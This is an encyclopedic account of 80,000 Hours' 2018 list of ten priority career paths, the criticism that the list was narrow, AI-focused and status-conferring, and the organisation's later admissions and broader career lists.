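# 80,000 Hours' "priority paths": the career list of 2018, the criticism of it, and how it was rebuilt

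## 2017–2018: the list of ten priority paths and how it was used

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and gives free advice on how to enter them. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in 2011 and named it after the rough number of hours in a full-time working life. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In August 2018 it published a list of ten "priority paths", the types of role it most wanted its readers to enter. Work on artificial intelligence (AI) took the first two places. Critics called the list narrow. 80,000 Hours accepted part of the criticism and has revised its rankings several times since.

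The 80,000 Hours website had 1.6 million unique visitors in 2018, while the team averaged about eight full-time employees. In its review of that year, 80,000 Hours cited a survey of the EA movement in which 25% of the people who got involved in 2018 had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, up from 9% in 2016. For many newcomers, the list of careers was therefore also an early indication of what the movement valued.

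The advice starts with global problems and then moves to jobs. 80,000 Hours scored problems on scale (how much better the world would be without the problem), neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it) and solvability (how far extra effort would get). The scores are logarithmic. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a difference of two points means a factor of ten, so six points means a factor of a thousand. On its baseline assumptions in 2016, the organisation ranked risks from AI first of ten areas and rated them over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last. Readers could change the assumptions in a quiz and get a different ranking.

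If a gap of that size is even roughly right, it outweighs most differences between jobs. But an error of two points in a single score changes the gap tenfold. By 2018 the organisation was concentrating on AI, biological risks, research into global priorities, the growth of effective altruism, and better decision-making in institutions. This choice reflects longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a central moral priority.

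### The change of advice before the list

80,000 Hours defines career capital as the skills, connections, credentials and money that let a person have more impact later. Two years at a consulting firm mostly build flexible career capital, which helps in many careers, while two years at a biosecurity institute mostly build the narrow kind, which helps in few.

The older career guide favoured flexibility because people gain more from transferable skills when they are less certain about their future work, as Effective Altruism Concepts' *Career capital* explains. In the book version of the guide, which 80,000 Hours (2023) has kept online, the chapter on early jobs warns against two mistakes, one of which is failing to build flexible career capital. Many readers responded by applying to consultancies.

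80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) lists that outcome among the year's problems. Some of the most engaged readers were heading for consulting, software engineering and technology start-ups, which the organisation considered rarely the best start for someone focused on its top problems. Most such people, it now wrote, should enter a priority path directly, or perhaps go to graduate school. It gave three reasons:

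- Narrow career capital in a top problem area is usually worth more there than the flexible kind.
- Many jobs with immediate impact build good career capital anyway.
- "Discount rates" on committed, suitable people had risen in some paths, meaning that a year of their work now was worth a good deal more than a year of it later.

80,000 Hours described all this as readers misunderstanding its views. That is only partly fair to the readers, since 80,000 Hours concedes in the same entry that the guide put too much weight on flexibility and that a page ranking careers had consulting and technology entrepreneurship at the top.

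80,000 Hours' *Before committing to management consulting* later made a fuller argument, comparing strategy consulting with a job at a good nonprofit in a top problem area. The organisation chose nonprofits because people often consider them the weakest early step for career capital. Consultants mostly meet other consultants and corporate clients, and they learn about whatever their project involves, such as the IT systems of Japanese banks. They rarely manage anyone in their first few years, whereas junior nonprofit staff often manage volunteers or freelancers early. Consultants also learn to improve the systems of large companies, but most of the organisations 80,000 Hours recommended were academic institutes or nonprofits with fewer than 50 employees. Consulting was clearly better only for building savings. The organisation guessed that someone with an offer from a top firm had at least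 a 65% chance of finding something better through a wider search.

The evidence for this was thin. 80,000 Hours drew on people it had advised over seven years, some of whom took corporate jobs and then came back to work on its priority problems. Those who returned did not seem to have gained more useful skills or reached senior posts sooner than people who had focused on impact throughout, though 80,000 Hours added that they were not obviously worse off either. Remembered cases like these are a decent reason to doubt that consulting gives a large boost, but a weaker reason to tell most people to skip it.

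The third of the 2017 reasons was weaker by the end of 2018. In the appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours reported that it had begun the year assuming very high discount rates, following a survey of EA leaders, but had then found arguments for low ones. It ended the year giving some credence to high, low and even negative rates, but still advised people to enter a priority path directly.

The old guide stayed too. 80,000 Hours had planned a clarifying article for January 2018 and a rewrite of the guide later in the year. It drafted two major articles and published neither, because Todd was short of writing time. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* accepts that the old article was still misrepresenting its views, and that a warning note at the top came a year late. Meanwhile the guide's front page drew about 154,000 views in 2018. Anyone arriving that year could read, on one website, that they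 should keep their options open and that they should commit early. (The pendulum later swung back: 80,000 Hours' *New series on building skills* describes readers who had come to underrate career capital.)

### The article of August 2018

80,000 Hours drew up its first explicit list of priority paths during 2017. It surveyed leaders in the EA community, analysed what was holding back progress on its top problems, and considered which paths it could most easily help people enter. Because of this last consideration, the list was partly a judgement about what 80,000 Hours could do for its own audience, rather than a ranking of all the world's jobs. The team spent about 5% of its time that year on research of all kinds.

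The public version, 80,000 Hours' *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far*, is dated 12 August 2018. A summary followed on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, under the bolder title *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*. The organisation thought the article was probably its most important publication of the year, because its views on the best paths had not been clear before.

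The article opens with a method that anyone could use to make a personal shortlist:

1. Pick the two to four global problems that seem most pressing.
2. Find the "key bottlenecks", the shortages that most hold back progress on each.
3. Look for careers that would relieve those shortages.
4. Concentrate on the ones with the best personal fit, meaning those in which this particular person is likely to do well.
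5. Estimate the impact of the leading options in numbers.
6. Narrow the list, or start again if nothing suitable is left.

Five broad categories of career come next. 80,000 Hours expected almost every graduate to find at least one good option among them. The first three are research in relevant areas, government and policy work bearing on the top problems, and jobs at effective nonprofits. The fourth is applying an unusual strength to a niche that needs it, which includes people whose talents don't match a standard role. The last, introduced with the word "otherwise", is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income.

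The ten priority paths are narrower. In the article's order, with a short gloss on each, they are:

1. **AI policy and strategy**: work on how governments and companies should handle advanced AI.
2. **AI safety technical research**: methods that stop AI systems from behaving dangerously.
3. **Grantmaker focused on top problem areas**: deciding which projects a foundation pays for.
4. **Work in effective altruist organisations**: jobs at the movement's own nonprofits.
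5. **Operations management in organisations focused on global catastrophic risks and effective altruism**: the hiring, finance, legal and office work that keeps them running.
6. **Global priorities researcher**: the academic study of which problems matter most.
7. **Biorisk strategy and research**: preventing catastrophic pandemics, natural or engineered.
8. **China specialists**: people with deep knowledge of China who can apply it to the top problems.
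9. **Earning to give in quantitative trading**: donating from a career in mathematical finance.
10. **Decision-making psychology research and implementation**: finding out how people judge better, and getting institutions to use the results.

The summary has no scores for the paths, so the numbering is weak evidence that 80,000 Hours thought the sixth better than the seventh. The list much more clearly reflects the organisation's ranking of problems. In effect, 80,000 Hours had worked through the first three steps of its own method with its own answers, and the list was the result. A reader who chose global health or factory farming in the first step would find no path devoted to either.

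80,000 Hours also warned that the paths were "extremely competitive", but called them great options for anyone who might be a good fit to test. Competition varied a lot, even within one path. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a profile of the first path from about 2021, puts the number of full-time technical AI safety researchers at perhaps 20 to 50, with only a handful of people working on policy or strategy with a long-term view. Until shortly before then, it had been very hard to get into AI policy research without being able to quickly become one of the top 30 or so people in the field. Government and policy positions, by contrast, could absorb hundreds of people.

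People who fitted none of the ten were meant to fall back on the five categories, which offered real but much less detailed guidance. The organisation thought that some government jobs were among the highest-impact options it knew and within reach of a significant fraction of graduates. It also published a supplementary article with suggestions by type of skill. But its new career write-ups that year mostly covered the priority paths, including operations management and China specialists. It was confident about "almost all graduates" but gave no estimate of how many people in each category would find high-impact work.

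### Tier 1 applicants and rated plan changes

80,000 Hours also used the list to decide whom to try to help. From mid-2017 it centred its work on what it called "upgrading". It published articles and podcasts about the priority paths, invited readers to apply for one-to-one advice, selected the most promising, and introduced them to people and jobs in the field. In September 2017, which 80,000 Hours regarded as a typical month, 3,042 of 162,640 visitors spent at least five minutes on a profile of a problem or career. The organisation received 225 applications for advice, put 43 in "tier 1" and advised 41 people.

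80,000 Hours placed roughly the top 20% of applicants in Tier 1, based on their chance of entering a priority path, their focus on social impact, and how much the organisation could help them. One typical case was a graduate in a quantitative subject from a top-20 university who had read about AI safety on the site and wanted to enter the field. Another was a doctor wondering whether to move into public health. The more impressive applicants of 2018 included two tenured professors. About 3,800 people joined a waiting list that year, and the organisation advised 217.

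80,000 Hours measured its success in "plan changes". It counted a plan change when someone reported that they had shifted their career plans because of the organisation and expected to have more impact as a result. Staff then rated the change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, according to how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much it raised the person's impact.

| Rating | Typical change in 2018 |
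|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging a share of income to charity because of 80,000 Hours, or switching degree subject for better career capital |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with AI safety in mind, a junior job at an EA nonprofit, or earning to give on about $200,000 a year |
| 100 | Entering a promising position in a priority path, such as AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or manager at an EA nonprofit |
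| 1,000 | Similar to a rated-100 change, with about ten times the impact (one case by the end of 2018) |

Each change earned as many points as its rating, so two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 earned 21 points. The middle rating, 10, often meant that someone had about a 10% chance of reaching a position rated 100. Staff updated ratings as they learned more, and a change that rose from 1 to 10 added nine points in the year of the upgrade. Staff could also give a negative rating when they thought the advice had made someone's career worse, and they had recorded five of these by the end of 2018.

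On a scale like this, a few people account for most of the total. 80,000 Hours recorded 1,713 points in 2018. Ten of that year's changes were rated 100, and each added at least 90 points even if it had already been rated 10, so ten people accounted for more than half of the year's measured impact. The 487 rated-1 changes accounted for less than a third. The organisation thought the scale still understated the differences between changes. Its best guess at the true values was 0.7 for a rated-1 change and 150 for a rated-100 change, a ratio of more than 200 to 1.

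Given those numbers, it made sense to spend an adviser's hour on one person close to a post in a priority path rather than on a hundred people making modest improvements. 80,000 Hours drew that conclusion and made rated-100 changes its main target for 2018. It set out to reach people aged 25 to 35 with relevant experience, and decided to replace the career guide, which it judged too basic for tier 1 readers. But the conclusion depended on the ratings, which rested on staff judgement and on people's own accounts of what had changed their minds. A check in 2019 found that those accounts had overstated the organisation's role.

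### Who could enter AI safety research

80,000 Hours did not know how able a person had to be to pursue technical AI safety, the second path on the list. The field had been its largest focus in 2017, and by the end of that year it counted over 15 graduate students who were aiming for the field because of its advice. Early in 2018 it asked some key people in AI safety who should attempt this path. They recommended it only for people who could get into one of the world's top three or so PhD programmes in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which systems learn from data. The organisation's own career review lowered the threshold to a top-ten programme, and it remained unsure which recommendation was right.

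Under the published standard, someone who could get into the eighth-best programme was a good candidate, but the experts would have considered them a poor one. As 80,000 Hours raised its bar, it recorded fewer plan changes into technical research. Some people it had advised in 2017 were still following the older recommendation, and it was not confident enough in the new one to tell them to switch. It later conceded that it should have put more effort into settling the question.

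80,000 Hours was reassured that graduate study in machine learning also prepares people for AI policy, engineering and earning to give. Its 2017 review had already warned against steering people into overly competitive options, such as AI safety research, where they might burn out or lose heart. One of its safeguards was to encourage them to gain some flexible career capital as a back-up, although it was telling most of its readers to worry less about such capital.

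## 2018–2020: the criticism that the list was narrow and conferred status

From late 2018, readers made three complaints about the priority paths, often together: there were too few paths, too much of the advice led to AI, and people had begun to treat the list as a guide to which jobs earned respect. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others. Adding paths would not have reduced the focus on AI if the new paths were all in AI, and covering every cause evenly could still have left readers feeling that their standing depended on getting a listed job.

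### Too few paths

Some of the bluntest criticism appeared on the organisation's own website. For 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors answer* (2020), staff asked people whose work they respected to name the organisation's biggest flaws, and published the answers anonymously. One contributor worried that people accepted the advice without question, because 80,000 Hours had almost no competition in career advice for effective altruists. Another, whose answer 80,000 Hours placed at the top of the page, objected to the idea that there were only "like 10 legitimate career paths". This contributor would have started from causes instead. Building AI safely takes researchers, but also managers, writers, people in government and information security, and perhaps people who can form alliances with other countries.

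One argument in the interviews applies to a list of any length. A small organisation gains little by researching a career that only three people could follow, so it studies paths that many people can take, and its list may omit the best career available to one of those three. Another objection was to ranking whole careers at all, on the grounds that the details of a particular job can matter as much as its field.

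The interviews are weak evidence of how ordinary readers reacted. The answers were unprepared, came from a hand-picked group, and didn't all agree. One contributor wanted 80,000 Hours to hire ten full-time organisers, each covering ten of the most influential American campuses. But the argument about the three people doesn't depend on anyone's reactions, and it is hard to fault.

An EA Forum post that 80,000 Hours cited in its review of 2018 made a more practical case for better career advice. Its author pointed out that most people who aim for very competitive careers end up in their back-up plans, yet the site offered almost no concrete help with making one. Career reviews scored ease of entry from 1 to 5 without explaining what a score meant. A career quiz recommended the British civil service whatever answers the author gave, though it had no question about whether the author was British.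 Many of the author's friends left the site demoralised.

80,000 Hours replied that it could either help a large share of graduates do somewhat more good, or work with fewer people and concentrate on the scarcest skills in the most pressing problems. It said it had chosen the second option because a few large career changes were easier to bring about and track than many small ones, and because nobody else was doing this work, whereas ordinary career advice was plentiful. Going broader would also have made the site worse for experienced readers, some of whom already found it too simplistic and stopped reading.

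The post's author accepted the choice but disputed the point about ordinary career advice, and considered most such advice outdated, dishonest or based only on people who had succeeded. 80,000 Hours also mentioned a planning tool with a "Plan Z" for when everything goes wrong, with examples such as moving in with parents and working at a deli. The author replied that many people lack such resources, and that the deli might turn them down.

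The narrow focus was reasonable for such a small organisation, but the movement kept sending everybody to it. According to one commenter, the official advice to leaders of local groups was to promote 80,000 Hours heavily, so newcomers encountered the most competitive careers in the world without first being sorted by experience or interest. Another commenter doubted that this was even good for impact, since advice that seemed to ignore what would happen to people if they failed might put off some who could have succeeded.

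It is unknown how many readers became discouraged. 80,000 Hours found it hard to tell how worried to be, because respondents to its impact survey overwhelmingly called its content motivating, even though it had explicitly asked for negative feedback too. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who had given up on the site were probably the least likely to fill in the survey.

Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours offered the best defence against the charge of narrowness, in reply to a reader who thought that about 99% of people had almost no chance in any of the nine paths then listed. Mayer wrote that many of the paths were broader than the reader assumed. AI policy, for example, included relevant graduate study, 161 jobs then on the organisation's job board, and others not listed there, such as working for a member of Congress. Mayer also counted people as "on a priority path" while they were still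 building the career capital to enter it.

This answers much of the complaint. Ten headings can cover thousands of jobs, and a reader who equates "AI policy" with a fellowship at a famous institute has misread the heading. But it doesn't help someone whose best option is outside all ten. Mayer also argued that much of the site taught people how to plan any career, and that this process should turn up good options outside the list.

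### Too much AI

The fullest argument about causes followed a post of April 2020. In *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide) within the effective altruism community?*, Todd (2020) set out where the organisation's effort would go:

- At least 50% would go on English-speaking people aged 20 to 35 who might enter a priority path, with a chance of success of perhaps 5% or more.
- About 30% would go on other ways of addressing its priority problems, or problems that might become priorities.
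- The remaining 20% would go on a wider range of roles and problems.

The priority problems included pandemics, nuclear security and extreme climate risks as well as AI. Todd gave no separate figure for AI, so the split doesn't show whether AI got too large a share. He planned no new detailed articles on global health or factory farming, although the job board listed 110 jobs in global health and 50 in factory farming. He invited other groups to fill these gaps and to advise people over 35 and people in countries where English is not the main language.

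The most popular comment came from a former organiser of local EA groups, posting as weeatquince, who was disappointed that 80,000 Hours had become so focused on the long-term future. The evidence was a few recollections. One person had drifted away from EA and pointed to 80,000 Hours as proof that the movement now cared only about the far future. Another had "pretended to be super interested in AI" to get career coaching. Weeatquince had also suspected an 80,000 Hours adviser of a hidden agenda to push AI.

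Weeatquince wanted advisers to be impartial between causes. Advisers could hold strong views and still help people reason towards their own, much as civil servants with political opinions give ministers impartial advice. Organisers of local groups already did this, which kept people with different priorities in one community.

Todd disagreed, mainly because broader coverage would move effort to areas where the organisation expected far less impact. Dropping the ranking of causes would also remove one of the most informative parts of the advice. If staff promoted causes they did not believe in, readers would misjudge what 80,000 Hours valued and feel misled when they found out. Todd preferred to leave advice on global poverty to people who prioritised it. GiveWell, the movement's largest adviser on donations, had set a precedent by covering only that area.

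The comparison with civil servants is weaker than it looks, because civil servants carry out someone else's priorities, whereas Todd thought the organisation's most important duty was to the people whose lives its readers might improve. If causes differ as much as the organisation's scores implied, an adviser gives up a great deal by staying impartial. Weeatquince was much less certain that causes differ this much, in which case impartiality sacrifices less and trust matters relatively more. They eventually agreed that this trade-off was their real disagreement and that a comment thread would not resolve it. Weeatquince also withdrew the claim that 80,000 Hours had clearly done something wrong, calling it perhaps overly harsh.

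Michelle Hutchinson, who advised readers for 80,000 Hours, suggested that advisers could seem to have a hidden agenda because they knew more about some fields than others. They had more contacts and reading to offer in the fields they knew best, which could look like pressure. She added that advisers had probably been too prescriptive in the past.

Another commenter, Khorton, remembered the old career guide as a neutral way to think about a career, and felt that by 2018 the aim had become "to recruit readers to work in AI and ops". Michael St Jules pointed out that the front page was about how readers could help solve the world's most pressing problems and did not mention longtermism, the commitment newcomers were most likely to dispute. Todd's case for open partiality depends on readers knowing about it in advance. He accepted that the organisation had sometimes presented itself as a more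 general source of advice than it was, and said that this impression had been hard to change.

### "Talent gaps" and the job applicants

Until late 2018, 80,000 Hours often wrote that the movement had "talent gaps", by which it meant that important projects lacked people with particular skills. Many readers took the phrase to mean that EA organisations were short of capable people in general, so a capable person could expect a job.

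*A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020) traces 80,000 Hours' message about talent gaps through several years of articles. In 2015 80,000 Hours urged readers to focus on talent gaps rather than funding gaps. In 2017 it wrote that the world desperately needed AI strategists, and in March 2018 it called operations management the biggest bottleneck in effective altruism. In November 2018 it published a clarification and proposed talking about specific "skill bottlenecks" instead. 80,000 Hours accepted that its wording had added to the confusion. It also concluded that it should have been more sceptical of a survey in which EA leaders put very high values on their recent hires, because it had given too little thought to how much senior staff time hiring and managing new people can take.

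The clarification came too late for some people, including a German medical graduate who published *After one year of applying for EA jobs* under a pseudonym in late February 2019. The graduate had applied for 20 positions, all in long-term causes, movement building, or supporting work such as grantmaking, and had received no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work. One, for a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours and ended after the second work test. The graduate had once ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications.

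The post gave a deliberately unfair version of what the movement seemed to be telling such people: "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." The author stressed that nobody had literally said this. Several of the author's acquaintances with similar records had also applied for at least five positions each without success.

The post is good evidence that the jobs were hard to get and the search was demanding, though the author had abandoned three of the 20 applications and one employer had decided not to hire anyone. Others did better, including a commenter who had spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018 and was by then working in the same Oxford programme. The post can't show how far the list of priority paths was responsible, as opposed to the talk of talent gaps or the people the applicants spent time with.

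### Ngo's argument about status

A month later, Ngo (2019), in *The career and the community*, offered an explanation in terms of the company they kept. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety at the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued that most effective altruists should spend their first few working years building career capital outside EA organisations. The movement's social life pulled new graduates the other way. The argument runs roughly like this:

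1. The people who give out money and advice work at EA organisations. They are older, more experienced and better connected than the newcomers.
2. They speak well of jobs at these organisations, because they believe in the work and don't want to run down their friends.
3. Newcomers admire them and want to stay in their circle, so these jobs become the default ambition.
4. Each organisation wants the best staff and so encourages as many people as possible to apply. The crowd of applicants then looks like evidence that the jobs are worth having.
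5. More applicants mean more rejections, which make the jobs more selective and so more prestigious.

Nobody has to lie or even exaggerate at any step, so Ngo concluded that "saying only true things is not sufficient for causing good outcomes". Earning to give, for example, turned out to be less useful than people had thought, and it became uncool without any leading figure having to disparage it.

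Prestige can also lead effective altruists to neglect a question they usually insist on, which is how much better they would do a job than whoever would otherwise get it. Ngo asked how much worse the sixth-best applicant to the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder in the movement, would be than the fifth-best. If the difference is small, the fifth-best might do more good by taking an influential job elsewhere and leaving the place to the sixth.

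In the version on Ngo's own site, *The career and the community* spreads the responsibility for this across the whole movement rather than placing it all on 80,000 Hours. Ngo thought 80,000 Hours was the easiest group to blame, but that someone who had discussed careers for hundreds of hours was unlikely to get a wholly mistaken picture from a few articles. Ngo had once believed that getting into AI safety would be easy, and had picked up the idea mostly from fellow students.

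The mechanism is plausible, and each step describes something people ordinarily do. The evidence for it is thin, and Ngo warned at the outset that the post made many unsubstantiated claims. Max Daniel, who commented on the post, had asked roughly ten people for career advice in 2018 and came away sensing that those at the centre of the movement favoured EA organisations, though few had said so. Daniel wondered whether the impression came from guesses about what others approved of rather than from anyone's actual views. A comment under *Don't optimise for social status within the EA community* calls the extra status of EA jobs the most significant mismatch between status and expected impact, but this is also one member's impression. Another commenter on Ngo's post thought that only a few years earlier the bias had been against working at EA organisations.

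Some people also wanted to work at EA organisations because they had ruled out the other recommended careers. By August 2020, one commenter on *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* had talked to about 50 people who wanted such jobs. Many had settled on nonprofits because they felt unsuited to policy or academia and did not want to earn to give among colleagues who didn't share their motives.

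Convenience mattered as well. *Getting People Excited About More EA Careers* (2019) quotes an applicant for whom EA jobs were simply "the positions I heard about", partly through emails from 80,000 Hours. In the same discussion, the applicant said that an email about biosecurity jobs would have been enough to prompt an application. But the applicant also imagined that joining a major EA organisation would feel like having made it, while years of training in another field would feel like still waiting. Convenience and status both influenced this applicant, and no survey had tried to separate the two motives.

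### What the replies left unanswered

In a later comment, Ngo applied the argument to the list itself, saying that most existing jobs in the first six priority paths, and arguably in the China path too, lay inside an "EA bubble". Hutchinson thought this was true of only two of the six, work in EA organisations and operations management. Hutchinson argued that people could work on AI policy in a government department or a think tank such as RAND, and that academics could study global priorities at almost any university.

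Ngo and Hutchinson were partly discussing different things, since Ngo meant the jobs that existed and Hutchinson was mostly describing where such work could be done. Neither gave a count. Hutchinson conceded that the jobs people heard about within each path were skewed towards EA organisations, and that the job board had the same skew. Mayer went further in an August 2019 comment on *Keeping everyone motivated* (2019), arguing that the overwhelming majority of high-impact roles lay outside organisations that identified with effective altruism, and that most people in the movement should take jobs in places like governments, foundations and large companies.

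These statements address the criticism that the list was narrow. They do little to address the criticism that it conferred status, because Ngo's argument holds even if all of them are true. Ngo had noticed that when critics called 80,000 Hours misleading, the organisation tended to point to pages as evidence that it had said the right thing all along. Ngo took no position on whether it had. A page that recommends government jobs does not change whom newcomers admire at a conference. Mayer came close to conceding this, admitting that "the concreteness of a list of top options" drew people in and that the organisation did not yet have a great answer.

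In April 2019 someone about to join the staff addressed status directly. Writing in a personal capacity, they argued against picturing a single "big list" of careers on which a higher place earns more esteem. Each person has a different list of available options, the writer argued, and can only do the best thing on it. Nobody should be ashamed of failing to enter a career that was never open to them, and shame wouldn't open it anyway. This seems right ethically, but as a remedy it relies on individual readers resisting a pressure that, if Ngo is correct, comes from everyone around them.

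80,000 Hours' own advising was also scarce. According to Todd, its advisers could speak to only about 20% of applicants, and nearly all the people they spoke to had at least a 5% chance of getting into a priority path or something close to it. The low threshold is a fair answer to the charge of elitism, and Todd added that about half the staff at EA organisations had not attended a top-20 university. But 19 in 20 people with a 5% chance will not get in, so much of the intended audience could expect to fail at what the organisation most wanted them to try, and would need others in the movement to still think well of them afterwards.

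Ngo proposed building that movement deliberately, and argued that its members should say plainly that people remain welcome when their bets fail, show real gratitude to anyone who gives away 10% of a salary, and send more of the most committed graduates into a wide range of fields. Careers advice could do only part of this. Todd's reply to weeatquince at least accepted that 80,000 Hours should pay more attention to its effect on the community's culture. The organisation had already listed its failure to do so among its mistakes.

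## 2019–2020: what 80,000 Hours admitted and how it broadened its advice

80,000 Hours kept a public list of its mistakes and added to it at each annual review. The entries for 2019 and 2020 cover many of the critics' complaints. The organisation admits in most of them that it communicated badly or overlooked something, but it does not say in any of them that it had recommended the wrong careers.

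### Culture, and jobs outside the movement

In its December 2019 review, 80,000 Hours wrote that it had paid too little attention to its effects on the culture of effective altruism. It had focused on people who could fill the scarcest roles, many of them outside the movement, and had assumed that other organisations were better placed to guide the community. It had also worried that outsiders would feel unwelcome if it seemed to write only for effective altruists. By late 2019 it had changed its mind, partly because so many people joined the movement through its website. It now thought it plausible that its effects on culture would matter more in the long term than the changes to career plans it was counting.

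In practice, staff began to give culture somewhat more weight when choosing projects, but remained unsure which values to promote. Some outside advisers feared that the organisation was harming the culture in certain ways, and 80,000 Hours listed their concerns in an appendix to the review. At a recent forum, leaders of the movement had suggested showing more warmth and appreciation, encouraging people to have a rich life outside doing good, and looking more widely for expertise and careers. The first suggestion is close to what Ngo had asked for. But the entry doesn't mention status or prestige, so it leaves open whether 80,000 Hours accepted Ngo's explanation of how certain jobs become admired.

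In 2018, staff at 80,000 Hours noticed that people in the movement were too focused on jobs at EA organisations, given how few there were, and suspected that their own miscommunication was partly to blame. They published one post making the point, but the complaints on the EA Forum still came. 80,000 Hours concluded that it should have repeated the message in short posts and on its podcast. It recorded some episodes on the subject and enlarged its job board, almost entirely with vacancies outside EA organisations, which partly corrected the skew that Hutchinson had acknowledged. It did not say whether its own list had contributed to the problem, although work at EA organisations and operations management were two of the list's ten entries.

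80,000 Hours also regretted not explaining sooner which services it would not provide. It thought its annual reviews had made this clear, but newcomers looking for career advice are unlikely to read them. Todd explained it in a post in April 2020, and 80,000 Hours accepted that doing so earlier might have encouraged other groups to fill the gaps.

One of the 2020 entries is about a web form for people interested in becoming China specialists, the eighth path on the list. Around 2017 the site had invited them to "speak to us", but the form led to an outside contractor, who was not expected to reply to everyone. About 200 people had filled it in before 80,000 Hours discovered the problem in mid-2020. At least one of them, and probably more, wrongly believed that the main advising service had turned them down. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that this could have put some people off effective altruism,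 and redirected the form to its main application.

### The false impression about AI

80,000 Hours wrote in an entry from 2020 that, from about 2017 to 2019, it had seemed to focus on AI to the exclusion of other promising longtermist areas. As one of many examples, it cited a November 2019 EA Forum post whose author thought 80,000 Hours cared only about finding recruits for AI safety.

Mayer tested this impression with an informal poll early in 2020, asking several highly engaged members of the movement how important they thought 80,000 Hours considered AI compared with other longtermist priorities, and then asking the staff for their views. The members overestimated how highly the organisation valued AI careers, relative to those other priorities, by a factor of two to five. They also overestimated the share of the movement's labour it wanted to go to AI by a factor of about two.

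The second result puts a rough upper limit on the share the staff wanted. If the members' guesses were about double that share, it can't have been much more than half, because no one could sensibly guess above 100%. For instance, if the staff had wanted 30% of the movement's labour to go to AI, the members would have guessed about 60%.

80,000 Hours did not say how many people Mayer asked, how they were chosen or how widely their answers varied, so these figures are only a rough guide. They are still awkward for the organisation, because highly engaged members should have been among the best informed. Ngo had doubted that a few articles could badly mislead such people, but the people polled were mistaken about 80,000 Hours itself. They may have picked up the error from its articles or from one another.

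80,000 Hours admitted that it had given a false impression, but it did not retract its ranking, and AI safety remained its top priority. The poll compared AI only with other longtermist priorities, such as preventing pandemics, so it is not evidence for or against weeatquince's complaint that the organisation had become too focused on the long-term future in general.

The simplest remedy would have been a blog post saying that most effective altruists should not be working on AI. 80,000 Hours decided against it because a similar post it had once published about earning to give "created a much stronger meme than we intended". It feared that readers would overreact again, this time by abandoning the problem it considered most pressing.

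This fear was reasonable, since the organisation's advice about flexible career capital had already sent readers to consultancies. But by July 2022 it thought its recent content was more likely to understate its view of AI than to overstate it. It could have corrected this without giving readers a slogan by publishing the share of people its staff wanted to see working on AI. The closest it came was to say that its views roughly matched the average answers in a 2019 survey of the movement's leaders.

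Instead it took several milder steps, some of which it had been considering before the poll. It released a podcast interview with Ben Garfinkel that aired concerns about the movement's focus on AI, and it published longer lists of problems and careers.

### The longer lists

The first list, from June 2020, covered global problems that might be as pressing as 80,000 Hours' existing priorities. They included great power conflict, voting reform, the governance of outer space, and the risk of a totalitarian government that never falls. The organisation's later audio version covers 30 issues.

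80,000 Hours could recommend these problems without changing its ranking, because each additional person working on a problem tends to add less, and a movement that explores new areas may find something better. Many of the organisation's advisers guessed that 5–20% of the movement's resources should go to issues the movement had not historically worked on much, and 80,000 Hours thought the actual share was well below that.

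The list of careers followed within days. A version from August 2020, 80,000 Hours' *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, contains 14 options. To compile it, staff asked six advisers which paths people undervalued, including any that 80,000 Hours itself undervalued. If two advisers suggested the same path, staff leaned towards including it. The table shows six of the options.

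| Option | Why it looked promising | Why it was not a priority path |
|---|---|---|
| Policy work outside AI and biological risks | Could improve international cooperation or reduce extreme climate risks | 80,000 Hours had not yet worked out the best roles or routes in |
| Information security | Could protect dangerous technologies from theft and misuse | 80,000 Hours had spent little time studying how people succeed in it |
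| Research management | Frees very productive researchers from administrative work | Typically has less impact than a priority path for someone equally good at both |
| Public intellectual | Can spread important ideas to many people | Has room for very few people, and can do harm by spreading mistaken ideas |
| Founding a nonprofit | Can fill a gap that no existing organisation covers | Most new organisations struggle, and a bad start can set a field back |
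| Historian of large social trends | Could explain what causes turning points such as the industrial revolution | Has few academic posts and often poor back-up options |

Research management was the only one of these six that 80,000 Hours left off the priority paths because it expected the work to do less good for someone who could succeed equally in either. It thought information security might be as promising as the priority paths for many people, and said the same of much of the policy work. A career could therefore be missing from the 2018 list because a small team had not yet studied it, which a reader of the original article could easily have missed. One of the anonymous contributors had warned of something similar.

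The method suited a list of ideas to explore, but it would have been too weak for firm recommendations. An entry needed only two votes from six advisers, and the organisation had chosen all six. The entries were also still changing. In June the list included becoming a specialist on Russia or India, and by August it had added other countries that might become powerful within a few decades.

The new list did a lot to address the complaint that there were too few paths, but less to address the focus on AI. Two of the 14 options, AI hardware and non-technical jobs at AI laboratories, were directly about AI, and staff included information security and formal verification (proving mathematically that software behaves as intended) partly because they might make AI safer. Staff had also chosen every option for its effect on the long-term future, so the list offered little to readers committed to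 global health.

These options weren't obviously easier either. 80,000 Hours described the ideal candidate as self-motivated, creative and inclined to think rigorously about where to have the most impact, often while working with colleagues who didn't share that aim. Someone who had just failed to get a job in a priority path would have found new ideas here, but little help carrying them out.

### Wiblin on the crowding into a few employers

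Robert Wiblin, who ran the organisation's podcast, argued in *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems* (2020) that many people whose main aim was a better long-term future were too focused on a handful of EA, longtermist or AI organisations. Some of those organisations were doing great work, he wrote, but they could not hire thousands of people any time soon, and they were not the natural place for most people to start a career.

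Wiblin thought people might be drawn to these organisations for several reasons. The organisations publish and promote most of what they do, so they are easy to find online. People enjoy working with friends and with colleagues who share their outlook. A job there also feels safe and legitimate because acquaintances can see at once that it is worthwhile, whereas someone on an unusual path has to work out alone whether it is doing any good. 80,000 Hours and others had also talked about these organisations more in the past.

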